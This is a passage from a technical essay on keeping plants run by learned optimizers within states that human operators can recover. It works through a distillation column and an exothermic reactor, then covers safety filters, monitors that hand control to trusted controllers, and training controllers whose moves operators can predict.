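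The comparison can reveal three kinds of fault. The aircraft and the display may end up in modes of different kinds, for example one unsafe and the other apparently safe. The aircraft may make a change that the display does not show, or the display may indicate a change that the aircraft cannot make.

A later paper, *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008), generalized the method and added a simpler example that includes human delay. A driver approaching a junction sees the light turn yellow and has to stop or get through before it turns red. The yellow lasts 4 seconds, the junction is 10 meters across, the car can brake at 4 m/s², the speed limit is 24 m/s and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

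At the speed limit, the car travels 36 meters before the driver reacts and another 72 while braking, so stopping takes 108 meters. In 4 seconds it travels 96 meters, so it can clear the junction only if it starts within 86 meters. A driver between 86 and 108 meters away will run the red light whatever they do. With no reaction time, the car could stop in 72 meters, and that zone would not exist. The display the researchers had in mind would tell the driver which action is still possible.

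The same check shows what a column display must include. Two states at 98 look identical on a screen that shows only the current value, even if one is drifting at 0.1 a minute and the other at 0.4. The first is recoverable in eight minutes and the second is not, so the operator needs to see the drift as well. The method only checks whether the information is on the display. Oishi and colleagues assume that the user takes in all of it, which is optimistic for a control room in the middle of an upset.

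### The exothermic reactor at 350 K

A deviation in the exothermic reactor reinforces itself, whereas the variable in the column drifts at a steady rate, so the calculation is different. The usual example comes from the textbook *Process Dynamics and Control* by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle. Two course notebooks, *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* and *CSTR system*, reproduce its equations and numbers.

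Feed enters a 100-liter tank at 100 liters a minute, so the contents turn over about once a minute. The feed is at 350 K and carries 1 mole of reactant per liter. A jacket at temperature Tj cools the tank. With c for the reactant concentration and T for the tank's temperature, and time in minutes:

dc/dt = (1 − c) − k·c

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209·k·c + 2.09·(Tj − T)

k = 7.2×10¹⁰·e^(−8750/T)

At 350 K the rate constant k is almost exactly 1 per minute, so the reaction uses up half the reactant. The reaction heats the tank by about 105 K a minute and a jacket at 300 K cools it at the same rate, so the tank is in balance, but only at exactly this point.

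To see what happens nearby, let x be a small deviation in concentration, y a small deviation in temperature and u a small change in the jacket temperature. Keeping only the terms proportional to these gives the linear model:

dx/dt = −2x − 0.0357y

dy/dt = 209x + 4.38y + 2.09u

The 4.38 is the source of the trouble. Each degree of extra temperature makes the reaction add 7.47 K a minute, while the flow and the jacket together remove only 3.09. Depletion of the reactant slows the growth but does not stop it. The model's eigenvalues, which are the rates at which its two natural patterns of deviation grow or shrink, solve

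s² − 2.38s − 1.29 = 0

and are +2.83 and −0.45 per minute. The positive one means that a deviation grows as e^(2.83t) and doubles in about 15 seconds. After one minute, the time the eight-minute budget allows for noticing the problem, a deviation of 1 K would have become 17 K.

### Holding the reactor by hand

An operator might try to hold the reactor at 350 K by cooling the jacket whenever the tank warms and heating it whenever the tank cools. The simplest version is proportional correction, in which the jacket moves by K degrees for every degree of deviation, after a delay θ:

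u(t) = −K·y(t − θ)

With no delay, any K above about 1.1 keeps the reactor steady. With a delay, each correction responds to a temperature that has since changed. If K is too small, the temperature runs away, and if it is too large, late corrections overshoot and the swings grow. As the delay lengthens, fewer values of K work, until none do.

To find where that happens, put the correction into the linear model and look for solutions that neither grow nor shrink:

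(s − 2.83)(s + 0.45) + 2.09K(s + 2)e^(−sθ) = 0, with s = iω

Comparing the angles of the two terms gives the delay at which the reactor would oscillate steadily at frequency ω:

θ = [arctan(ω/2) + arctan(ω/2.83) − arctan(ω/0.45)] / ω

Proportional correction fails for every K if the delay is longer than 0.154 minutes, or about 9 seconds. This limit occurs at a frequency of 4.7 radians a minute and a K of about 2.4. In those 9 seconds, the operator has to read the temperature, choose a new jacket temperature, enter it and wait for the jacket to reach it. An operator with other things to look after could not do this for long.

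To recover, the operator therefore has to move the reactor to a different operating point. With the jacket still at 300 K, the reactor has a stable steady state near 324 K, where only about 12% of the reactant reacts. Another steady state, near 370 K, is unstable with these numbers. The cold state is the safe region for this reactor, though the company would not choose to run there.

Whether an operator can reach the cold state depends partly on which way the temperature drifts after the optimizer stops. If it falls slightly, the reactor settles into the cold state without any help. If it rises, the operator has to cool the jacket hard, for example to 290 K, and keep it there. In the linear model, this reverses the rise as long as the temperature has risen by less than about 11 K. A 1 K deviation grows that large in 50 seconds, and the real deadline is shorter because the reaction speeds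 up faster than the linear model predicts. An operator who takes a minute to notice the problem therefore cannot reliably reach the cold state by hand.

Back-off also gives the operator much less extra time in the reactor than in the column. In the column, each extra unit of distance from the limit adds 2.5 minutes at a drift of 0.4. In the reactor, doubling the distance between the operating temperature and the limit adds about 15 seconds.

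### The delay rule

For the simplest unstable process, with one variable that grows at rate λ when left alone, proportional correction can work only if

λ × θ < 1

If the product of λ and the delay could reach 1, the reactor's λ of 2.83 per minute would allow a delay of 21 seconds. The actual limit is 9 seconds because the concentration lags behind the temperature. Reactant builds up when the tank is too cool and then fuels the next temperature rise. A product of 1 is therefore optimistic for real equipment, and a margin below it is sensible. A controller that also responds to how fast the temperature is changing can tolerate a longer delay, up to twice as long for the simplest process. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Exothermic Tank Reactor* (2006) adds this derivative term to the controller of a similar reactor to make it more stable and responsive.

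Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, had a person stabilize a process that became steadily more unstable until the person lost control. The degree of instability at which the person lost control depended mainly on the person's effective time delay.

The task later became a routine test of crew performance. In *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, Allen and Jex gave it to four men living in a sealed space station simulator. Each man used a stick to keep a line on a screen from running off the edge. His score was the rate of instability at which he lost control of the line, roughly the inverse of his delay. Scores stabilized after about 100 attempts, with a residual spread of only about 7% of the mean, though most of the men kept improving slightly during the 90 days.

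A harder version of the task required the men to anticipate where the line was going. They lost control at lower levels of instability because the extra thinking time lengthened their delay. An operator who watches the trend to compensate for a slow response has the same difficulty.

In longer practice runs, the same men held a line that grew at a rate of 2 per second. That is about 40 times faster than the reactor, so a person who did nothing else, with a fast display and a jacket that responded at once, could probably hold the reactor at 350 K. But those runs lasted about two minutes, and plant operators have other screens to watch. They also type setpoints instead of moving a stick. To get its own version of this figure, a plant could run the task through its real control screens, with the real jacket lag included. This would give a delay for each operator to compare directly with λ.

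### Moving several variables at once

A policy that adjusts 13 valves at once, as the one on the Kawasaki crude unit does, may have put the unit in a state that a person can leave only by moving several valves together. Moving them one at a time takes longer and puts the plant through states that neither the optimizer nor the operator would choose, with some valves in their new positions and others still in their old ones. For example, if an operator cuts the steam to a column before cutting the feed, liquid that would have boiled off collects at the bottom, and the level may reach its limit before the feed cut takes effect.

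To test whether an operator can recover a state by hand, engineers can find the smallest number of variables that must move at the same time to keep the plant within its constraints during recovery. If only one must move at a time, a single operator can manage with patience. Two may be possible with practice. With more than two, the state is recoverable only if some automatic control keeps working.

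### Instruments and procedures that no longer fit

An operator also needs readings that are accurate in the state the optimizer has reached. Many level instruments, for example, measure pressure at the bottom of the liquid and convert it to a height using an assumed density. If the liquid is 10% less dense than assumed, a true level of 80% reads as 72%. An estimate of product purity that engineers fitted to old operating data can be wrong for the same reason the policy's simulator can. Written procedures may also require starting conditions that the unit no longer meets, or list alarm settings chosen for the old operating point.

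*Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for deciding which measurements operators need. It picks the smallest set of readings that meets mathematical conditions for situational awareness, and those conditions vary with how much the user trusts the automation. The paper applies the method to a standard model of a power network with 118 connection points. The method assumes that the system behaves linearly, which a plant in an unfamiliar state may not do, and it doesn't check that the readings it selects are accurate.

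### Whether the path back is safe

A safe state may also be hard to leave. In the reactor's cold state, the tank holds nearly 0.88 moles of reactant per liter, compared with 0.5 at the operating point. If an operator warmed it quickly to 350 K with the jacket at 300 K, the reaction would heat the tank almost 80 K a minute faster than the jacket cooled it. *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* includes a similar restart, with the tank full of fresh feed and the jacket at 290 K. The reactor settles down if it starts at 341 K but runs away if it starts at 342 K. Operators can get this reactor to safety by hand if they act early enough, but they should probably leave the return to 350 K to an automatic controller.

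In *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, Gandhi and Mhaskar studied how to choose a temporary operating point while equipment is being repaired. Their simulated reactor, which differs from the textbook one, is heading for an unstable operating point at 393 K when its heating valve fails shut. Without heating, the controller cannot hold the reactor there, so it has to move it to another point until the valve works again.

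Gandhi and Mhaskar compared two points at which a reactor could be parked while a valve was out of service. One was at 396 K with 1.05 kilomoles of reactant per cubic meter, and the other was at 393 K with 0.93. The controller could reach both, but when the valve came back after about eight minutes, it could return to normal operation only from the second. The two points would look much the same to an operator watching a screen. Gandhi and Mhaskar therefore require that the reactor be able to reach a parking point with the equipment that still works, and that normal control be able to bring it back. Their controller was automatic, so a person would need wider margins on both requirements.

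### Estimating the set for a whole plant

Computing which operating points are recoverable may be impossible for a real refinery unit. The exact method divides the range of each variable into a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and four, as in Matni and Oishi's landing model, need 100 million. The 24 key factors that the Kawasaki system monitors would need 10⁴⁸. Reachability methods that use simpler shapes can handle more variables, but only by approximating the dynamics or the sets. In *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues applied reachability analysis to the descent, flare and touchdown phases of a landing.

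The objection is right about the whole set, but operators only need to know whether the states their optimizer actually uses are recoverable, and a simulator can estimate that one state at a time. Engineers start the simulator in a state from the optimizer's record and stop the optimizer, with or without a fault. A simple program then acts as the operator, doing nothing for eight minutes and then making one permitted move at a time. If the plant reaches the safe region without crossing a constraint, the state counts as recoverable for that fault. If 300 such trials, drawn at random from the optimizer's states and a list of faults, all succeed, the failure rate for that mix is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

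*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) already provides much of the software needed, though it was built for a different purpose. It uses language models to answer questions about a learned policy, and was tested on a benchmark with four connected water tanks. A user can ask what would happen under a simpler strategy, such as an on-off controller. The system then writes that controller as code, replaces the policy with it and simulates the result. The same procedure would work for a controller that waits eight minutes before acting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their forward simulation needs a model of the process, which may not exist for a real plant.

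Which states appear recoverable depends on the simulated operator. A program that follows one written procedure will fail in some states that a good operator could save, while a program that searches for the best possible moves will succeed in some that no person would. If the simulator is right, a state is probably recoverable when the simple procedure works, and almost certainly not when even the search fails. Tests with real operators are much slower, so engineers can reserve them for the states where only the search succeeds.

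All of this depends on the simulator, and a simulator fitted to plant history is unreliable for states the plant has never run in. With a physical model, engineers can vary uncertain quantities such as heat transfer and accept a state only if the recovery works across the whole range of values.

A state that is safe for one unit may be bad for the next. The cold reactor sends mostly unreacted feed downstream, and the equipment there has to handle it. Gandhi and Mhaskar, in *A Safe-parking framework for plant-wide fault-tolerant control*, extended their parking method to several linked units. They separated faults that one unit can contain from faults that require action downstream. A simulation that stops at the reactor's outlet would miss the second kind and overestimate how many states are recoverable.

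## Keeping the optimizer where operators can recover the plant

An operator who needs eight minutes can stop a rise of 0.4 a minute in time only if the column variable is at 96.8 or below when the rise begins, but the optimizer holds it at 98. Engineers can close that gap in several ways, from a simple cap on the setpoint to software that checks every move and takes control away from the optimizer when necessary. Researchers developed most of these methods to keep a plant within its limits under computer control, which is easier than keeping it where a person could take over.

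### Fixed bounds on setpoints and moves

The simplest method gives each setpoint or valve a permitted range and a largest permitted change per step:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max and |u − u_prev| ≤ Δ

Here u is the optimizer's new value and u_prev is its last one. The control system brings any value outside these bounds back within them. The bounds need no model of the plant and apply whatever the policy does, even if a failed sensor gives it wrong readings. Limiting the size of each move also helps at a takeover, because the valves are still close to where they were a few minutes earlier. ENEOS Materials relied partly on rule-based limits at Yokkaichi. DeepMind (2018) held the AI system that controls cooling in Google's data centers to a "narrower operating regime" for safety, and accepted smaller energy savings in return.

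The plant can go wrong even when every optimizer output is within its bounds. Setting each of the 13 valves on the Kawasaki crude unit to either end of its usual range gives 8,192 possible combinations, and operators have probably run very few of them. In the exothermic reactor, tight bounds do harm because they take away the cooling that any controller would need to stop a runaway. If the jacket temperature can move only 1 K either side of 300 K, it can reverse a temperature rise of about 1.1 K at most.

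### Back-off that grows with takeover time

For the column, the distance to keep from the limit is the fastest drift the operator must be able to stop, multiplied by the takeover time:

0.4 × 8 = 3.2

This margin lowers the setpoint from 98 to 96.8. Manual operation held the average at 95, so the margin gives up 1.2 of the optimizer's 3-unit gain, or 40%. Each minute cut from the takeover time raises the setpoint by 0.4, or 13% of the gain. Cutting the takeover time below five minutes doesn't raise it further, because the variable's normal swing of 2 already limits the setpoint to 98.

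A setpoint of 96.8 covers only faults that start while the variable is at or below its average, which is about half the time. A fault that starts at the top of a swing, at 98.8, leaves the operator three minutes. Covering those faults too requires adding the swing of 2 to the margin.

| Takeover time (minutes) | Highest setpoint if the fault starts at the average | Gain kept | Highest setpoint if the fault starts at the top of a swing | Gain kept |
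|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.8 | 60% | 94.8 | None |
| 6 | 97.6 | 87% | 95.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 98 | 100% | 96 | 33% |
| 3 | 98 | 100% | 96.8 | 60% |

With full cover and an eight-minute takeover, the optimizer would have to run the column slightly further from the limit than operators did by hand.

Research on learned controllers already commonly uses back-off, but to cover uncertainty in the process while the policy is in control. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020), for example, replaces each constraint g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) + b ≤ 0, where b is the smallest back-off that keeps the process within the constraint with a chosen probability. This back-off shrinks as control gets steadier, but the margin operators need for takeover does not, and it may have to grow as they lose practice.

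Back-off fails if the fault is faster or the operator slower than the engineers assumed. It is also nearly useless in the reactor, where doubling it gives the operator only about 15 more seconds.

### Penalties in the training reward

Engineers can also teach the policy to avoid a limit by subtracting from its training score whenever a variable crosses it:

penalized score = score − β·max(0, x − 100)

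The weight β sets the penalty for each unit over the limit, and the policy learns to balance that penalty against profit. Suppose running the column one unit closer to the limit adds 1 point a minute to the score and a typical crossing subtracts 500. Moving closer then raises the score as long as it causes less than one extra crossing every 500 minutes, or about three a day. A larger β makes crossings rarer but doesn't rule them out.

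Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training until the expected total of violations is within a budget κ:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

Each c is the violation at one step. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls this statistical safety, because the average over many runs can meet the budget while individual runs break the limit. Process plants typically need hard safety, which means meeting the constraint at every step.

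*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such methods help on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated benchmark plant with 52 measured variables and 12 that the controller can move. The study exposed policies to sensor noise, delays and faults, and scored each on violations, worst cases and recovery time. Of the deployed policies trained with PPO, a common algorithm without constraints, 29.4% failed. With a Lagrangian penalty added, 14.2% failed. Robust MPC, a conventional controller designed to tolerate model error, failed in 11.2% of cases.

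Penalties did even worse in a harder test. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained 288 policies to control a simulated batch polymerization reactor directly, with a large penalty for breaking limits. Only 58 completed all 50 test batches, and the best of those broke a limit in 1.54% of states. They then confined the learning algorithm to an expert's operating recipe, letting it choose only 14 numbers, such as feed rates, temperature setpoints and controller gains. The resulting policies broke no limits in the 50 batches and finished more than an hour faster on average than the same recipe with fixed, hand-picked numbers. An operator taking over mid-batch would also recognize the recipe.

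Penalties alone can be enough for easier processes. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used penalties to train a policy for a factory's air compressors. In a simulation of one representative day, the policy kept the pressure under the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They left rare and adversarial conditions for later work. Penalties are weakest in those conditions because the policy seldom encounters them in training.

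For the column, engineers could start the penalty at 96.8 instead of 100. The policy would then learn to avoid states the operator cannot recover, but would still enter them whenever the expected profit outweighed the penalty.

### Keeping the policy near the plant's history

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy directly on plant records, without a simulator. The algorithm estimates the long-run score of each possible move, including moves nobody has tried, and favors those with the highest estimates. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that the policy then learns to exploit the most inflated estimates.

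The remedy is to mark down moves that the records do not support. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, choose each move by maximizing

μ(x, u) − κ·σ(x, u) − λ·|u − u_prev|²

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and κ sets how cautious the controller is. The last term discourages large moves. They tested the method on a simulated start-up of a polymerization reactor, using records of 100 start-ups under conventional controllers. With κ at 0, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. In those runs the controller raised the coolant to its maximum of 400 K, although the coolant had never been above 344.4 K in the records, and the reactor ran away to more than 550 K. With κ at 3, none of the 15 failed and the reactor stayed below 356 K.

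These results come from a single simulator that started in the same state every time, with only the measurement noise varied. The method offers no guarantee for a real plant, but it is the only one here that deals directly with unfamiliar states. But with a different uncertainty model and κ between 0.5 and 1, the controller scored highly even though, in a typical run, every step after the first 20 hours lay outside the recorded range of conditions. A good score is therefore poor evidence that operators would recognize the plant's state.

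Keeping the optimizer near the historical data also doesn't protect the column's margin. Under manual control the variable wandered between 90 and 100, so 98 is well within that history. The data also has to come from periods when operators ran the plant. After four years of automatic running, most recent records describe what the optimizer did, and a policy retrained on them could move steadily away from anything a person has controlled. Engineers should keep the older records as the reference.

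### Filters that replace a proposed move

A safety filter checks each of the optimizer's moves before it reaches the valves and, if the move would lead to a violation, substitutes the closest safe move. The filter has to look ahead because meeting every limit now does not guarantee meeting them later, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

One type of filter uses a barrier function b, which measures how much room is left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. In a simple version, the filter solves this problem at each step:

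minimize |u − u_policy|²

subject to b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α·b(current state)

With α at 0.1, the room can shrink by at most a tenth per step. If the room is 100 − x, a column variable at 98 can rise by at most 0.2 in the next step, and one at 99.5 by at most 0.05.

The guarantee holds only if some available move always satisfies the condition, and with 100 − x that is not true. The column takes two minutes to respond, so a variable at 99.5 that is rising by 0.4 a minute will cross the limit whatever the filter does. The function has to count the drift r as well, roughly as

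b = 100 − x − 2r

Constructing a valid function is generally difficult for nonlinear plants. A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by looking for a complete escape plan at every step:

minimize |u₀ − u_policy|²

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, N − 1, with x_N in S

Here x₀ is the current state, f is a model of the plant, g ≤ 0 stands for all the constraints, and S is a small region where a simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. The filter allows the policy's move if some plan that starts with it satisfies the constraints and ends in S. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the move that allows such a plan. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a filter that cannot find a new plan carries out the rest of its previous plan and then switches to the simple controller.

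If the model is right, the filter always keeps the plant within its constraints. Small errors in the model can make the filter fail, so *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the filter works.

Filters have done well in simulated tests outside process control. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), learned policies broke constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without a filter. With a filter, they broke none under nominal conditions. To be useful, the filter also had to accept enough of the policy's proposals. On a robot arm, a strict acceptance test accepted only 4.4% of them, while a more flexible test accepted 97.1%.

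A filter also leaves the policy's goals unchanged. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy kept reaching toward an obstacle while the filter kept blocking it, and the robot oscillated violently. Training with the filter switched on does not necessarily fix this, because if the filter turns a mild request and an extreme one into the same move, the policy earns the same score for both. In a plant, the same conflict could leave valves swinging just as an operator has to take over.

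A safety check can block normal operation along with bad proposals when the operating point is on a limit, as happened in a simulated distillation column. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model, not a reinforcement-learning policy, proposed purity setpoints for the 40-stage column every five minutes. A checking program simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead against nine constraints and kept the last accepted setpoints if it found a violation. Of its 590 interventions, 534 arose because the product specification was exactly on a safety limit. Engineers therefore have to choose the check and the back-off from the limits together.

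### Why a filter does not protect the operator

A computer carries out the escape plan in a safety filter. It starts immediately, can move every valve at once and adjusts them at every step. Suppose an automatic controller needs only the two minutes the column takes to respond. It can stop a rise of 0.4 a minute from any value up to 99.2, so a filter built around it would allow the variable to go that high. The operator can stop the same rise only from 96.8 or below. Between those values the column is safe only while the controller is on, because the operator could not stop the rise in time. Similarly, a filter with a fast jacket controller behind it would allow the exothermic reactor to stay at 350 K indefinitely, although a busy operator could not hold it there by hand.

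The filter may also stop when the policy does, if both run on the same computer or read the same failed sensor. The operator then takes over the plant in a state that was acceptable only because the filter was running.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), human takeover requires a bounded handover delay, and if the delay is longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. A predictive filter for a plant could include this condition if engineers limited its escape plan to moves that an operator could make after an eight-minute delay. Schoellig and colleagues describe a related method, model predictive shielding, which allows a learned move only if a simulation shows that a fixed backup policy could recover from the resulting state. The backup could be the program that stands in for an operator in simulator trials.

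Such a filter must simulate what happens when the optimizer stops, not just project the current trend. The optimizer may be holding the column steady by constantly countering a disturbance, so the measured drift is zero until it switches off. The simulation must also include the faults the operator is supposed to survive. Both additions make the filter more cautious, more computationally demanding, and more dependent on the model in states where the model is least reliable. Jang and colleagues list human override among the problems their method leaves open.

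### A monitor that switches to a trusted controller

A monitor can take control away from the policy instead of correcting its moves. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard arrangement: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system. The monitor needs a definition of the region from which the safe controller can recover, and it has to switch while the plant is still inside that region.

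In the column, suppose the monitor checks once a minute and the safe controller needs two minutes to stop a rise. At a drift of 0.4 a minute, the monitor has to switch to the safe controller at 98.8, since the variable could reach 99.2 before the next check. If the only fallback is an operator who needs eight minutes to take over, the monitor has to raise the alarm at 96.4. An optimizer holding the average at 98 would trigger that alarm almost continuously, so a monitor for human takeover works only with a lower setpoint.

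This method gives the strongest protection against a bad policy. If the engineers have calculated the region correctly, the plant stays within its limits whatever the policy does, and nobody has to understand the policy to be sure of that. Switching to the safe controller also keeps the column under control while the operator works out what has happened. However, the optimizer can only take the plant to states from which the safe controller can recover it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges that range for mobile robots by keeping several safe controllers and calculating their regions for the current conditions. At Yokkaichi there may have been no suitable controller to switch to.

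The region is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Jang and colleagues apply a related test before a policy goes into service. The test approves the policy, rejects it or, if the evidence is unclear, leaves a conventional controller in charge. Only 4.4% of the approved policies failed, but the figure rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. In the 30% case, the failure rate was 9.2% if the researchers kept recalibrating the test.

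### Whether recoverability is worth its cost

Engineers who object to the takeover margin have a reasonable case. It costs money every hour to guard against a fault that may come once in several years. A trip would stop the plant before anyone was hurt, and the optimizer may well prevent some of the upsets that used to lead to trips. The margin also depends on the drift and the takeover time, which are both uncertain. If either were half as large, the margin would be 1.6, which the normal back-off of 2 already covers, so it would cost nothing. If the takeover took 16 minutes, the setpoint would have to be 93.6 and the optimizer would be worse than manual operation.

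The other side replies that running at 98 gains less than 3 units once the cost of failed takeovers is subtracted. Suppose those 3 units are worth $1 million a year and a trip costs $2 million. The margin costs $400,000 a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents more than one trip every five years. A company that does not know how often its operators take over, or how often they fail, cannot tell whether the margin saves money. The calculation applies only to limits that protect quality or production. Where crossing a limit could injure someone, few engineers would accept the trade, however large the gain.

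For the column, the second argument seems stronger on whether to count the missing cost, but it does not justify a fixed margin of 3.2. On the same figures, each minute cut from an eight-minute takeover is worth about $133,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of training and better alarms. The setpoint could also depend on staffing, with 98 allowed when a practiced operator is at the panel and can take over in five minutes, and 96.8 when one person is covering two units at night.

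## Training controllers whose moves operators can predict

An operator needs eight minutes to take over the column and spends four of them working out what state the plant is in. That step would be shorter if the operator already had a good idea of what the optimizer was doing and about to do, and a shorter takeover allows a higher setpoint. Engineers can train a policy to be predictable in this way, though most of the methods come from robotics and games.

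### Predictable moves and legible moves

A robot's motion is predictable if someone who knows its goal would expect that motion, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out by watching. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that the two can conflict. If a robot hand reaches straight for one of two neighboring objects, its motion is predictable, but observers can't tell which object it is reaching for until late in the motion. If it swings wide of the other object, its goal is clear earlier, but its path is less predictable.

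Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both ideas into scores:

predictability = e^(−C)

legibility = ∫ P(goal | motion up to t)·f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

C is the cost the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. P is the probability the observer gives to the true goal after seeing the motion so far, and f gives more weight to the early part of the motion.

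Researchers tested the scores on 432 people recruited online. Some drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how well the two matched. The more predictable path scored 0.8 higher on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and did better with the more legible path. Both effects were small, and the predictable path had no advantage when the mover was a two-armed robot. When the researchers asked five more people how that robot would reach, they got five different answers. Operators may disagree just as much about what a learned optimizer will do, so engineers have to find out what operators expect.

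Operators at the column know what the optimizer is for, so in steady running they mainly need predictable moves. When the aim changes, they also need legible moves, which reveal the new aim. Suppose less steam reduces the variable, and the optimizer starts lowering the variable's average from 98 because the feed is about to change. If it trims the steam in the same small steps as its routine corrections, the operator may not notice for several minutes. One early cut, clearly larger than a routine correction, would reveal the change. But an operator would probably take a huge cut for a fault. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that too much exaggeration made observers less sure of a robot's intent, so their method limits how far a motion can depart from what observers expect.

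*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's motion and fallback behavior become more predictable as its uncertainty grows. Without special training, a learned policy may well become less predictable, because its moves are likely to be strangest in states far from its training data.

### Smaller and steadier moves

The simplest method subtracts something from the training score for every large or jerky move:

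score = profit − w₁·(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)² − w₂·(uₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)²

Here u is a valve position, and w₁ and w₂ set the weight of each penalty. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes that rewards in process control often include a penalty on control action, much as MPC objectives do. The second penalty, on jerkiness, matters more for prediction. A valve that goes 40, 42, 40, 42 and one that goes 40, 42, 44, 46 both move by 2 each time, so they get the same first penalty. The second penalty is 16 a step for the valve that swings back and forth and zero for the one that ramps up, whose next position is easy to guess.

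A policy learns from such penalties only indirectly, through an estimate of its long-run score that may be poor. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, apply the penalty to the neural network's output directly. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximizes

J − λ_T·|π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)| − λ_S·|π(sₜ) − π(s′)|

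J is the usual training objective, π(s) is the policy's move in state s, and s′ is a random state near sₜ. The λ_T term makes successive moves similar. The λ_S term makes the policy choose similar moves in similar states, so that measurement noise does not make the valves jitter.

Mysore and colleagues first tried CAPS on a task in which the policy only has to close a gap and the ideal move equals the gap. Standard algorithms learned something close to on-off control, while CAPS came close to the ideal. They then trained policies on four benchmark tasks with four algorithms, and CAPS made the control smoother in all 16 combinations. Its effect on the score varied. In one combination, on a pendulum, roughness fell by 87% and the score got 13% worse. In another, on a simulated four-legged walker, roughness fell by 74% with no loss in score. On a real drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost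 80% compared with an earlier learned controller.

According to *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the λ_T term did more of the smoothing in those experiments. The λ_S term may matter more to operators, who learn to predict a controller by seeing it respond the same way to the same situation on different days.

Either term could be dangerous in the exothermic reactor. Smoothness terms discourage strong responses to small deviations, and if they pushed the jacket correction below the 1.1 degrees per degree that the reactor needs, the reactor would run away. Smooth moves can also be unexpected, such as when a policy gradually opens the wrong valve.

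### Lower entropy and operators' habits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a plant in a given state can go to several next states with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p·log p, which is zero when the next state is certain. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train policies to maximize

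E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − k·h

where h is the average entropy per step and k sets how much reward to give up for predictability. The algorithm learns a model that predicts the next state, and estimates h from the size of the model's errors.

On a simulated highway, cars trained this way drove about 10% slower than cars trained with a standard algorithm and stopped overtaking. They received less reward per step but more per run, because their runs lasted longer. At a roundabout, they kept a constant high speed to get through the complicated part as fast as possible. Similarly, a plant policy might hold the column well below 98 because the column is steadier there, which costs money but helps the operator. It might also rush through a change of feed, even though an operator would want it to go slowly.

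Jarne Ornia and colleagues define predictability as how easily standard inference algorithms can predict the next state. This is also not quite what operators need, because a policy that repeated the same strange valve sequence every hour would score very well.

A more direct penalty compares the policy with a model of what operators would do:

J − β·E[(u − u_op(s))²]

Here u_op(s) is the move that a model fitted to old plant records predicts an operator would make in state s, and β is the weight. The column's records come from operators who held the average at 95, so the model would keep predicting moves back towards 95 and the policy would be penalized for staying at 98. Engineers could partly avoid this by having the model predict moves from the distance to the setpoint. The policy could then run at 98 and still respond to a rise of 1 as operators used to.

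### Learning only the settings

Engineers can also rule out many strange moves by letting the algorithm tune a controller whose form operators already know. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* builds a PID controller into the policy, and the neural network chooses only the gains. The PID formula calculates the change in valve position instead of the position itself, so a sudden change in gains does not disturb the process.

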